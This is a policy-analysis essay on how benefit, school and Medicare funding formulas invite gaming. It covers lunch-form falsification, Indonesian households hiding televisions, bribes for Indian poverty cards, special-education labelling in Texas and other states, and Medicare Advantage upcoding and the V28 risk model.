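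The clerk said she and her colleagues had made a lot of mistakes. Random mistakes should have gone in both directions, but far more of these made pupils eligible than ineligible. Investigators thought the evidence pointed to deliberate falsification but was not conclusive. They could analyse forms for fewer than half of the school's pupils, so the true number was almost certainly above 88.

Other school staff falsified forms for their own children, which makes it harder to tell whether they meant to benefit their families or the schools. The Chicago Board of Education Office of the Inspector General's *Annual Report 2012* (2012) describes 26 investigations of lunch benefits received by the children of principals and assistant principals. In 21 of them, investigators found a current or newly promoted school leader at least partly to blame. Two assistant principals said they had falsified forms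 to bring more funding to their children's schools. One said she felt pressured, she believed by the district's central office, and a principal said that when he was a teacher, his own principal had coached him to falsify forms. People caught cheating have a reason to blame their superiors, but the schools did stand to gain, since one state grant alone was worth $770 per eligible pupil in 2010.

It is unclear how much all this raised Chicago's total. Census data suggested that about 67% of pupils should have qualified. The inspector general put this at roughly 20% below the district's figure. Honest errors and false statements by parents could account for some of the difference. Before the 2012–13 school year, the district declined a federal option to base its count on families receiving food or cash assistance. The inspector general presumed that accepting it would have sharply reduced the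 district's funding.

Schools can also raise the count, and make it more accurate, by finding poor children whose parents never sent in a form. New Jersey districts held sign-up fairs and a barbecue lunch, and districts in other states gave out gift cards. The New Jersey comptroller worried that districts promoted the forms without warning parents about false statements or giving them a knowledgeable person to ask. Even when districts checked forms, they sometimes made errors in the applicant's favour. Newark continued reduced-price lunches for the two children of a city employee whose pay stub showed she earned about $13,000 a year more than she had reported.

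Matching pupils to benefit records takes the decision away from the school. In the inspector general's 2025 report, more than 250,000 Chicago pupils counted as poor, only about 54,200 of them because of a form. But a family can still mislead the benefit agency. Earlier investigations in Chicago found that some school employees' households had left their salaries off applications for public aid, and their children then qualified automatically. In New Jersey, one child appeared on the list of benefit recipients even though the state had refused the family's application. After the Chicago review, the district said it planned to stop using free-meal status to divide money among schools and was considering census data instead.

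### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Gaming appears to have been lighter in Indonesia, where the government surveys about 25 million households every few years to decide who receives benefits. People can see which possessions the interviewers ask about, but the government has never published the formula. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested whether asking about a possession made people less likely to own it or to admit owning it.

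For the 2015 survey, the researchers and the government randomly assigned extra questions to the country's 34 provinces. Households in some provinces reported whether they owned a flat-screen television, while those elsewhere reported how many rooms they had. A second random assignment determined whether households answered a question about mobile-phone SIM cards or one about a modern toilet. The government did not use the answers in its formula, but households could not have known that.

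About six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 290,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the benefits survey had asked about flat-screen televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points, or 15%, less likely to report owning one. Nationally, about 11% of households reported owning one. By March 2017 the difference had shrunk to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect in either year.

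The researchers then checked sales figures from television retailers. If people really had owned 15% fewer sets by the first follow-up, sales would have had to fall by about 61%. The researchers found no sign of a fall and could rule out one of more than about 4%. People had hidden their televisions or lied about them rather than buying fewer. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, although those estimates were much less precise.

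Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people lied about televisions because they are easy to hide and look like a sign of wealth. Interviewers usually walk through the house, so it is harder to lie about the number of rooms. The researchers estimated a version of the formula that included the new questions. Under that version, a household could raise its chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying that it owned a television, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for lying about any of the other items.

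The experiment does not show how much people lied in the benefits survey, because the other provinces were never asked the television question and so could not serve as a comparison group. People may have lied more in that survey, where money was at stake, than in the follow-up, which was unrelated to benefits. The experiment also tested only single questions under a secret formula and did not examine whether officials altered answers. It is good evidence that a proxy-means test need not change what people buy, but much weaker evidence that the resulting poverty scores are accurate.

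### Detailed rules and corrupt officials

Indonesia's formula uses many facts about each household, so it is hard for a family to work out how much it would gain from one lie. More detail can also make a poverty estimate more accurate, at least if the people applying the rule are honest. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) shows that when they are dishonest, adding poverty indicators can make benefits less likely to reach the poor, because a more accurate rule may be harder to enforce.

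Suppose a village official is allowed to give poverty cards only to families without land. A neighbour who sees a landowner with a card knows that the official broke the rule. If the rule instead combines a dozen facts into a score, the neighbour would need to know all twelve to be sure, so the official can sell cards with less fear of getting caught. The simpler rule will exclude some poor families that own a little land, but it may work better in practice.

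Niehaus and colleagues collected data on India's Below Poverty Line cards, which identify households as officially poor. Less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to hold a card. An earlier version of *Targeting with Agents* describes both effects as weak and violations of the rules as widespread, so the bribes did little to keep ineligible households out. The study tested conditions that must hold for extra eligibility criteria to make the allocation worse, but it did not show that adding criteria had made it worse.

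Whether a detailed rule helps depends on who is likely to cheat. A household answers the questions once and cannot test different answers, but an official who handles thousands of records can reuse one set of answers that scores low enough. SISBEN's questions allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, yet one municipality used nearly the same combination for 45,000 people.

The worst manipulation in these cases happened where the same people could profit from a low figure and enter or approve it in bulk. Colombian municipalities could do both, and so could the Chicago clerk on a smaller scale. An American parent can falsify only a few forms, but false forms can still add up if nobody asks for proof. Indonesian households could hide a television, but they didn't know whether it would help and couldn't approve their own applications.

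It is harder to say how much of the protection came from secrecy. Colombian municipalities already controlled the data before 1998, but there was no clear drop at the cut-off until they received the formula. That suggests secrecy helped even under local control, though voters in those years were still asking for interviews more than for low scores. American income limits have to be public so that families know whether to apply. Keeping them secret would not have stopped the Chicago clerk, who had both the limits and the forms showing parents' true incomes.

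## Does paying schools per disability label create more labels?

Whether a slow reader has a learning disability is partly a matter of judgement, unlike a family's income, and the people who judge mostly work for the district that receives the money. The best evidence on how districts respond to this incentive is *The impact of fiscal incentives on student disability rates* (Cullen, 2003), a study of Texas in the 1990s. Districts there labelled more children when each label brought in more money, though the effect was modest. It is much harder to tell whether the extra children needed the label.

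### How a child gets a label

The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act sets the procedure American schools follow for labelling a child as disabled. A teacher, parent or other adult refers the child, and a psychologist or other specialist tests them. To qualify, the child must have one of the disabilities listed in the law and must need special education because of it. The school then writes a plan of services, and the parents must approve both the label and the plan.

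Each step leaves room for discretion. Cullen reviews studies from the 1980s that found the first referral affected a child's placement more than the test results did. Some examiners seemed to pick tests that would confirm what they already suspected. Someone must also judge whether a mild difficulty holds the child back enough to qualify.

Most of this discretion falls in four categories: learning disabilities, speech impairments, emotional disturbance, and "other health impairments", which include attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) reports that together they cover more than 90% of special education pupils in Texas. The usual signs are poor schoolwork and bad behaviour, which many children show from time to time, so identifying these conditions takes much more judgement than identifying deafness or blindness.

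Labels also tend to last. In Ballis and Heath's data, more than 70% of pupils who were in special education in fifth grade, at about age ten, were still there in ninth grade. Under weighted funding, one referral can therefore bring in money for years.

A district still has reasons not to label more students. Testing is expensive, the services may cost more than the state pays, parents can refuse, and an unusually high count may attract an audit.

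### Texas in the 1990s

Comparing districts that receive a lot per label with districts that receive little would be misleading, because poor districts tend to have more disabled children and may also get more state aid for each one. Heavy labelling can even change a district's own rate of payment. Cullen needed a change in the payment that districts had not caused, and used one that resulted from a court case.

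Texas counted a disabled pupil as about 1.7 pupils. It measured a district's wealth by dividing its taxable property value by this weighted count. Each extra label therefore raised the district's measured need and lowered its measured wealth. The courts then ruled that the state's method of moving money from rich to poor districts was unconstitutional. From 1993–94, Texas instead made the richest districts give up the tax they raised on property value above $280,000 per weighted pupil.

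This gave rich districts a new reason to label students as disabled. Each label added about 0.7 to a district's weighted student count, which let the district keep the tax revenue from another $196,000 of property. At a hypothetical tax rate of 1.5%, that would be $2,940 a year.

In the richest districts, about 9% of the total, the average gain from one more label rose by 55% in one year, from $2,051 to $3,186. In the other districts, it fell by about 8%. Over the six years Cullen studied, disability rates grew nearly twice as fast in the richest districts as in the others.

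Cullen then analysed 1,020 districts from 1991–92 to 1996–97, allowing for each district's existing trend. To keep a district's own labelling from distorting the result, Cullen used the payment the rules would have produced for a district of that size and wealth. When the extra revenue per disabled pupil rose by 10%, the disability rate rose by 1.4%.

That is 1.4% of the existing rate, not 1.4 percentage points. The invented Tennessee district in the first section had 300 disabled pupils and received $3,012 for each. If it responded like the average Texas district, a 10% higher payment would lead it to label about four more children. The state would spend about $90,000 more on the original 300 and $14,000 on the new four, so most of the extra money would go to pupils who already had a label.

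Small responses add up when payments keep rising. The revenue gain in Texas grew by about 9% a year, enough to raise the disability rate by roughly 1.3% a year. The actual rate grew by 3.6% a year, so the revenue gain explains over a third of the growth, close to Cullen's published estimate of nearly 40%. Rising child poverty could account for almost half, so funding was an important cause but probably not the largest.

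The details fit the theory that money influenced judgement:

- Physical disabilities did not respond to the payment at all. In the four loosely defined categories the response was larger than average, at about 1.7% for a 10% rise.
- The extra labels in primary grades were mostly for speech impairments, and in secondary grades for learning disabilities. Speech impairments made up about a third of all disability labels in primary grades but only 3% in secondary grades, where learning disabilities made up 87%.
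- Small districts responded most, especially those with only one school, where the people who refer children are close to the budget that benefits.

Districts may well have profited from labelling pupils as disabled. The median payment exceeded what the median district spent on teaching an ordinary pupil, while the mildest disabilities raised the cost of teaching a child by at most about 24%. Texas required districts to spend 85% of the special education money on disabled pupils, but its accounts did not clearly separate that spending from the rest.

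The estimate hardly changed when Cullen added total state aid per pupil to the analysis, which suggests that the response wasn't simply due to districts having more money to test and help children. A more serious weakness is that the result depends largely on the jump between 1992–93 and 1993–94. Without it, the estimated response in the loosely defined categories falls to about 0.3% and becomes too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some families with disabled children may also have moved to districts that were expanding their services, although that would probably have happened slowly.

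### Oregon's cap and Vermont's flat payment

A state worried about over-labelling can limit how many labels it pays for. Oregon used to reimburse districts for the extra cost of special education, then switched to paying twice as much for a disabled pupil as for any other, up to 11% of enrolment. In interviews that Cullen recounts, special education directors said superintendents had asked them to bring the count up to 11%. One director's district had tended not to label children in kindergarten but started doing so to raise its count, although staff were uneasy about it.

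Those interviews show that some districts treated the ceiling as a target, but not how many did. They also don't show that the kindergarten children were healthy, since the district may have been slow to help them before.

Other states set their ceilings higher, from 12.18% of enrolment in Utah to 15.4% in New Jersey. In North Carolina, where the ceiling is 12.75%, research summarised by Kolbe found that the ceiling reduced funding most in districts with many poor and minority pupils, because those districts also had more pupils with disabilities. Kolbe found no evidence that ceilings make labelling more accurate. Maine softens the effect by applying a lower funding weight to pupils above its ceiling instead of paying nothing for them.

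Vermont went further and replaced extra funding for each disabled pupil with funding based on total enrolment. Over the next three years, the number of pupils in special education fell by more than 17%. Most of those who returned to ordinary classes had minor learning disabilities or speech impairments, the same sorts of labels whose numbers had changed with funding in Texas.

Vermont is one small state, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The state later switched to reimbursing districts for part of their special education spending. A 2017 study by Kolbe and a colleague found that this may have encouraged some educators to label struggling pupils to get them help. Kolbe now lists Vermont's funding as census-based again.

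Comparing many states over time gives better evidence. *Funding Special Education by Capitation* (Dhuey and Lipscomb, 2011) examined states that adopted census-based funding between 1991–92 and 2003–04. Disability rates tended to fall after the change, mainly in categories that rely on subjective diagnosis. Rates fell immediately for milder disabilities and gradually for severe ones. Part of the fall among high school pupils came from their leaving special education sooner.

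Kwak (2010), in *The Impact of Intergovernmental Incentives on Student Disability Rates*, studied the same question in California, where rates also fell after the state adopted census-based funding. Education Week's *Special Education* (2003) reported an earlier comparison by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, which found that special education grew faster in the 1990s in states that paid what it called a "bounty" for each label than in states that paid a lump sum. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because the two groups of states may have differed in other ways.

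Census-based funding had drawbacks too. Dhuey and Lipscomb found that the state's share of funding fell and the local share rose. They also found signs that districts sent more pupils with severe disabilities to outside schools, which they interpret as a response to the new incentives. If a separate budget helped to pay for those places, that response would make sense, and part of the apparent saving would just be spending moved to that budget. They found weaker evidence that requests to settle disputes over services became more common.

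### Texas's 8.5% target

Texas later gave districts a strong reason to label fewer children. In 2003 the state faced an unexpected budget cut, and in 2004 legislators discussed capping special education enrolment to control costs. That school year the Texas Education Agency, which supervises the state's districts, introduced an enrolment target of 8.5% of students. Only 9% of districts met it then.

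The target was part of a monitoring system, separate from the funding formula. By 2016 the agency scored each district from 0 (best) to 3 (worst) on the share of its pupils in special education. A share of up to 8.5% scored 0, up to 11% scored 1, up to 15% scored 2, and anything higher scored 3. The agency said that only a score of 3 could lead to intervention by itself, while a score of 2 mattered if the district also did badly on other measures. Intervention could range from writing an improvement plan to a visit from outside monitors.

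Districts responded strongly even when the threatened penalty was small. Special education enrolment had been flat for five years, then began to fall sharply as soon as the first scores arrived in December 2004. Texas pays districts extra for each disabled pupil, so those that cut special education enrolment presumably gave up revenue to avoid a bad score from the regulator.

Few parents knew about the target until the *Houston Chronicle* exposed it in 2016. Federal officials then visited twelve districts and held public meetings across the state. The U.S. Department of Education (2018) concluded that the target had pushed the state's rate down from 11.6% in 2004 to 8.6% in 2016. It also found that Texas had failed in its legal duties to find children with disabilities, give them a suitable education and supervise its districts properly.

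Some districts had written the aim into their plans. One required its central office to review every request to start a referral. The U.S. Department of Education's *Texas Part B 2017 Monitoring Visit Letter* describes a superintendent who "leans on the administrators" when numbers are too high, because the school board leans on him. His district's rate fell from 12.5% to 7.8%. Elsewhere, schools kept struggling children in general support programmes for years before testing them, and told parents that a child's dyslexia was not "severe enough" for an evaluation. Federal officials found no evidence that the districts had been labelling children improperly before these cuts.

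It is hard to say how many children lost services. The number in special education fell by only about 32,000 between 2003–04 and 2016–17, while total enrolment grew by a million. If the share had stayed constant, roughly 153,000 more pupils would have been in special education in 2016–17. Ballis and Heath estimate a larger shortfall of about 225,000 because they start from a rate of 13% and multiply the fall of 4.5 percentage points by five million pupils. Both figures include children whom schools removed from special education and children whom schools never tested.

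Ballis and Heath studied the effects of removal by following 227,555 pupils who were already in special education in fifth grade before the target took effect. Districts with high rates had to cut the most, and younger pupils spent more years under the policy, so the economists compared how outcomes changed across year groups in high-rate and low-rate districts.

| Effect of the target in an average district | Percentage points |
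|---|---|
| Removal from special education | +3.7 |
| Finishing high school | −2.0 |
| Enrolling in college | −1.2 |

The harm fell mostly on poorer and minority pupils. If all of it came from removal from special education, more than half of the extra pupils removed would have failed to finish high school because of it. Ballis and Heath estimate a fall of 52 percentage points in high school completion for pupils on the borderline, which is so large that it deserves some suspicion. Pupils who were not in special education in fifth grade also became about one point less likely to enrol in college, so the target probably did harm in other ways. The averages in the table are safer to rely on because they do not depend on how the harm came about.

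Special education can also make it easier to graduate, because some pupils do not have to pass the state's exit exam. Part of the fall in graduation may therefore reflect more pupils having to pass the exam, not pupils learning less. Ballis and Heath argue that the exam cannot explain the whole fall, since graduation fell most among pupils who would very likely have taken it anyway. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas’ illegal special education cap* (2019) accepts that the harm was real but notes that the results do not clearly isolate the effect of the services. It also mentions another study that found little long-run benefit from special education.

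### The dispute over weighted funding

In August 2026 the American Institutes for Research published Kolbe's guide to state funding formulas. Its main conclusions include that there is "no evidence" that weighted formulas create incentives to label children or to avoid labelling them. Yet the guide later cites Cullen's study of Texas and reports that financial incentives caused about 40% of the growth in special education there. It also says that a 10% higher payment increased labelling by 2%, but Cullen's estimate for all disabilities together was 1.4%.

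The two statements are inconsistent. Texas had a weighted formula, under which a disabled pupil counted as more than one pupil, and Cullen measured what happened when the value of that weight changed. Kolbe could reasonably have said that the evidence is old and comes mainly from one state. The guide is right that most research in this area concerns census-based funding, but that research is also relevant to weights, because if labels fall when a state stops paying for them, some of those labels probably existed because of the payment.

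Kolbe also points to newer research suggesting that a district's total funding affects labelling. When underfunded schools receive more money, they tend to identify more pupils as having disabilities, even if the money isn't tied to disability. This can happen alongside the effect that Cullen found, so a district may label a child because the label brings in money or because it can finally afford the services.

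*Why Are More Students Being Identified for Special Education?* (Fatima, 2026) looked for an effect nationwide. Fatima scored each state on how strongly its formula rewarded labels, with census-based funding scoring lowest and reimbursement highest. States whose scores rose between 2021 and 2023 showed no clear difference in special education growth. States that introduced or strengthened payments tied to the intensity of services saw about 0.2 percentage points more growth overall, but slower growth in autism labels.

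Fatima takes this as a sign that funding affects which label a child gets more than how many children get one. That is plausible, especially in states like Tennessee, where the level assigned to a child can be worth more funding than the label, but the evidence is very thin. Both results pass only the loosest conventional significance test, which one in ten results would pass by chance if funding made no difference. Fatima tested two measures of funding against 13 outcomes, so we would expect two or three such results by chance alone. Medicare, which pays health insurers by diagnosis, offers much better evidence on whether funding leads to this kind of upgrading.

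The scoring is also crude. It ranks reimbursement as the strongest incentive, yet Michigan reimburses only 28.61% of what a district spends. If a newly labelled child needs $5,000 of extra services, the district gets back about $1,430 and must cover the other $3,570 itself. The district would gain financially from the label only if it was already providing most of the help. A score that puts Michigan at the top could easily miss a real effect elsewhere.

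Some of the written findings in Fatima's paper don't match its results table. For example, the text links smaller classes to fewer labels, but the table shows more labels in states with fewer pupils per teacher.

Cullen's design is much stronger than Fatima's. Cullen compares districts under the same state law, uses the actual dollar value of a label, and studies a large change that a court forced on the state. Fatima compares whole states over two years of recovery from the pandemic, when special education was growing almost everywhere, so finding no clear effect does little to weaken the Texas result. It does suggest that funding rules were not the main reason for the recent national rise.

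*Districts Are Buckling Under a Huge Spike in Special Ed Students* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that almost 20% of pupils in San Diego County are in special education, significantly more than a decade ago. California's census-based formula gives districts no extra state money for labelling another child, so something other than per-label funding must be driving most of the increase.

### When is a rate too high?

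A change in the rate alone does not show that schools were labelling too many children. A count can rise because schools are gaming the formula or because they are catching up on children who had gone without help. When a rate falls after a state adopts census-based funding, schools may be labelling fewer children unnecessarily, or they may be missing children who need help.

After Texas's target ended, the share of pupils in special education rose from 9.2% in 2017–18 to 15.5% in 2024–25, or from about 498,000 pupils to 858,000, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Special Education Enrollment*. Texas ERC (2025), a research centre at the University of Texas, attributes the start of the rise to the newspaper reports and the federal investigation. The share is now well above the 11.6% recorded before the target. The increase could include children whom schools had missed for decades,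 some over-labelling, or both. The state has also begun paying districts $1,000 for each initial evaluation, whether or not the child qualifies.

Children's outcomes after a rule change are more informative than the rate. The pupils who lost services under the 8.5% target did worse, which suggests that many of them had needed the help. But Texas also pressed districts to reduce the over-representation of Black pupils in special education. In a companion paper, *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, Ballis and Heath found that this second limit led to small gains in high school completion and college attainment for Black pupils. They think schools had been misclassifying some of these children.

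So a state can over-label some children while under-labelling others. According to an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, the overall target made Black pupils in special education 15% more likely to lose their place, while the limit on over-representation made them 5.5% more likely to. Their later attainment fell under the overall target but rose under the limit on over-representation. A single state-wide rate would have shown only a reduction in both cases.

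In Cullen's study, pupils from outside a district's largest racial or ethnic group were about twice as likely as other pupils to gain a label when the payment rose, although the estimates were imprecise. Districts may have sought the extra money by labelling children whose parents had less influence. The higher payment may also have led districts to help children they had previously ignored.

Choosing between those explanations requires checking what the money bought. Cullen and another economist, David Figlio, tried this with national data and found that the measured quality of special education seemed to decline in districts that had growing incentives to label children but could not raise their own taxes. Some of those districts may have been collecting money for disabled pupils and spending it on something else.

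## What has Medicare learned from paying by diagnosis?

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has much the same problem as a state that pays schools for each disability label. In 2026 it will pay private insurers about $615 billion, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. Each insurer's share depends partly on the diagnoses it reports, and insurers work hard to find them. Officials have redesigned the formula several times in response, and MedPAC estimates the results every year, so the evidence is far better than for any school formula.

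### Hospitals and the 1988 price change

Medicare had already had this problem with hospitals. It pays them a set price for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis. Many diagnoses had two prices, a higher one for patients with complications and a lower one for the rest. Hospitals also received the higher price for patients above a certain age until 1988, when officials dropped the age rule because age made little difference to the cost of treating patients without complications. They then recalculated the prices. On average, the higher price rose by 11% and the lower one fell by 6%, according to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

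These changes widened the gap between the two prices. If a hospital had received $5,000 for a patient with complications and $4,000 for one without, it would afterwards receive $5,550 and $3,760, so recording a complication would add $1,790 instead of $1,000.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. They recoded more where the price gap between codes was wider, and for-profit hospitals recoded more than others. In total, recoding brought in an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and no sign that they treated those patients more intensively or better.

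The higher payments therefore changed the diagnoses hospitals recorded and hardly anything else. Some of the newly recorded diagnoses may still have been accurate. Before 1988, a hospital had no financial reason to record an older patient's complications, because the patient's age already qualified the hospital for the higher price.

### How a diagnosis becomes money

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. The alternative, Medicare Advantage, pays a private insurance plan a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care that member uses. By February 2026 it covered 35.5 million people, or 55% of those eligible, according to MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026). If the sum were the same for everyone, plans would make money by avoiding sick people, so Medicare pays more for members it expects to cost more, which is the equivalent of weighted funding for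 schools.

The payment for a member is a base rate multiplied by a risk score, where 1.0 represents average expected cost. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the score from a person's age, sex, circumstances and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. Each group of diagnoses has a weight based on how much it adds to costs in traditional Medicare. If someone has several grades of the same condition, only the most severe counts. A diagnosis must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit, and the medical record must support it.

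*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. The plan then reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which has a weight of 0.186.

| Step | Without the obesity diagnosis | With it |
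|---|---|---|
| Add up the weights | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Divide by 1.067, to keep the national average at 1.0 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| Take off 5.9%, to allow for heavier coding by private plans | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Multiply by $12,000 | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The plan gains $1,968 a year, or 18%, for a man who is no sicker than before. Traditional Medicare gives his doctor little reason to record his obesity, because it mostly pays doctors for procedures.

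Extra diagnoses can cause overpayment even if every one is correct, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's less complete records. Suppose traditional Medicare covers 100 patients, ten of whom have a disease that raises their yearly cost from $6,000 to $10,000. If doctors record the disease in only five of them, the other five are counted as healthy and raise that group's average cost to about $6,211. If a private plan with identical patients records all ten cases, it will receive $10,000 for each of the ten and $6,211 for each of the other 90, or about $659,000 for patients who cost $640,000.

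### What heavier coding costs

Coding intensity is how many diagnoses a plan records compared with what traditional Medicare would record for similar patients. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) found that private plans gave their members risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. They used county-level data to help separate coding from health. When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's average health stays the same, so a rise in its average risk score probably comes from coding.

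Plans with close ties to doctors had the highest scores. In more recent work summarised by MedPAC, Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose family doctor joined a corporate practice. Such practices often receive a share of what Medicare pays the plan. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but the patients did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

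MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding, so even a complete fix for coding would leave most of the extra spending in place. Another $57 billion comes from favourable selection: people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. (Without either effect, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.) For example, two people with the same diagnoses can have the same score even though one of them avoids doctors. If that person is more likely to join a private plan, Medicare overpays even if the plan codes exactly as traditional Medicare would.

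Plans spend some of the extra money on benefits for their members. A plan that offers to provide standard Medicare benefits for less than a set maximum receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mostly on extras such as dental care and lower charges. A higher risk score raises the maximum. In an example from MedPAC, three plans serve the same people at a cost of $900 a month. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 gets a monthly rebate of $15 per member, one that codes its members at 1.03 gets $52, and one with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating gets $49. Heavy coding raises the rebate slightly more than a top quality rating does, so a plan that codes modestly risks losing members to one that can afford better benefits.

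### The flat reduction

Since 2010 the law has required CMS to reduce private plans' risk scores to account for their heavier coding of diagnoses. The cut was 3.41% in each year through 2013. Congress then set a minimum of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to 5.9% by 2018. CMS may make a larger cut but has never done so.

A flat reduction recovers money but does little to discourage coding. For the man in the example, it lowers his plan's payment by $686 if the plan leaves out his obesity and by $810 if the plan records it. Recording the diagnosis still brings in $1,968, compared with $2,092 without the reduction.

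The reduction also treats plans unfairly. In 2024 about half of the insurers studied, covering 16% of members, coded so modestly that they lost more from the reduction than they gained from coding. Eight others coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. If CMS had raised the reduction to 9.3%, enough to cancel the average effect of coding in 2026, it would have penalised the modest coders further and still left the heaviest coders with a net gain.

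Coding intensity soon outgrew the reduction. KFF reports that the part the reduction didn't offset rose from 2% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. By MedPAC's figures, the annual cost rose from $4 billion to $38 billion, although membership less than doubled. Correa and Patil say in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that plans adapted to the reduction by investing in technology and better coding practices. That is plausible, but plans' risk scores had been growing about 1% a year faster than those in traditional Medicare since at least 2008, so plans would probably have kept raising them even without the reduction.

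### The V28 model

Changing the weights has worked better than the flat reduction. Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a model that dropped some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. MedPAC estimates that this lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points. Coding intensity then grew faster than usual for a time, which suggests plans were learning which diagnoses the new model counted.

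CMS phased in a larger revision, V28 (the model's 28th version), from 2024 to 2026. It dropped angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest-coding fifth of plan contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also narrowed the definition of vascular disease. In 2022, adding a vascular disease diagnosis for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes raised his plan's payment from $8,010 to $11,630.

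Private plans had recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare and diabetes with complications far more often. In V28, CMS still pays for diabetes but gives all three grades the same weight, so a plan gains nothing by recording a more serious grade. Tennessee could similarly give its ten levels of disability funding the same weight, but a district would then get the same amount for a child who needs a little help as for one who needs constant care. V28 has that drawback too, because it underpays plans for the sickest diabetic patients if their complications are real.

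*Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk* (Johnson, 2026) compares the old model with the new one, V28, using the same year's data. Under the old model, private plans' 2024 scores were 18% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Under V28 they were 9% higher. The fall was generally largest for the heaviest coders. Scores fell by an average of 11.5 points for insurers that had been 20% to 25% above traditional Medicare, and by 1.6 points for those that had been up to 10% below it. The targeting was rough, though. Three insurers mentioned by MedPAC had all been between 14.5% and 14.9% above traditional Medicare under the old model, but were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% above it under V28.

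MedPAC estimates that coding intensity under the models used for payment fell from 17% in 2023 to 14% in 2024, and projects 10% for 2026. The flat reduction brings the 2026 figure down to about 4%. MedPAC's estimate of the total overpayment fell from 20% in last year's report, which covered 2025, to 14% in this year's. That drop overstates V28's effect, because part of it arose from coding growing more slowly than MedPAC had expected, even under the old model. The 10% projection is also based on only one year of V28 data and does not explicitly account for plans adapting to the new weights.

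A few diagnoses still account for much of the problem. Johnson examined the ten conditions that had contributed most to coding intensity under the old model. The codes that V28 dropped made up 30% of the difference in how often private plans and traditional Medicare recorded those conditions. Another 52% came from just 29 codes that V28 kept, mainly those for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. In UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015), Geruso argued that the conditions easiest to manipulate should count for less. But heart failure and diabetes are expensive to treat, and if CMS dropped them, plans would again have a reason to avoid people who have them.

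V28 has cost members less than insurers warned. An analysis cited by KFF found that in V28's first two years, insurers passed on 17% to 24% of the expected fall in payments through lower benefits or higher charges. They had passed on about half after earlier payment cuts. Average rebates reached a record in 2026.

### Diagnoses from chart reviews

V28 changed how much diagnoses add to payments, but plans kept most of their ways of finding them. One is the health risk assessment, in which a clinician asks a member about possible illnesses, sometimes at home. Another is the chart review, in which the insurer or a contractor searches past medical records for diagnoses that nobody reported at the time.

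In 2022, 9 million groups of diagnoses that affected payment came only from chart reviews, and MedPAC estimates that these brought plans $24 billion in 2023. Diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments brought in $15 billion. The combined total was $34 billion rather than $39 billion, presumably because the two sets overlap, and it accounted for about half of all coding intensity. The other half came from methods such as paying doctors for each diagnosis on a form that the plan has partly filled in.

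Insurers could also use chart reviews to remove mistaken diagnoses, but they almost always used them to add diagnoses, according to a 2019 study by the health department's inspector general that Patil and Graham cite in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. The inspector general was particularly concerned about unlinked reviews, which do not identify the visit at which a doctor made the diagnosis. If nobody can find a visit, the plan may be collecting money for an illness that nobody is treating.

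In January 2026 CMS proposed that, starting in 2027, it would ignore diagnoses from unlinked reviews. It expected this to save $7.12 billion in the first year. It adopted the rule on 6 April, with an exception for people who switch insurers. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53%, compared with 1.78% without the exception.

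CMS also decided not to update the model's weights, which still rely on diagnoses from 2018 and costs from 2019. It said insurers needed more time to adjust to V28. Largely because of that decision, the average payment increase for 2027 went from the proposed 0.09% to 2.48%, or more than $13 billion. The $13 billion does not include the further 2.5% growth that CMS expects in risk scores. Patil and Schmidt note that CMS often revises its proposals upwards.

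The chart-review rule first affects payments in 2027, so its savings are still a forecast. KFF gives two reasons they could be smaller than expected. Only a third of the diagnoses added by chart reviews in 2022 came from unlinked reviews, and insurers may now put more effort into matching diagnoses to visits. Plans could also arrange new visits to record the same diagnoses. A Brookings Institution analysis (2026) warns that these visits would waste doctors' time and lead to care of little value. The rule would then replace some relabelling with a real response, but that response would mostly produce paperwork.

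The No UPCODE Act, a Senate bill, would go further by excluding all chart reviews and health risk assessments from the calculation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it could save $124 billion over ten years.

### The insurers' objections

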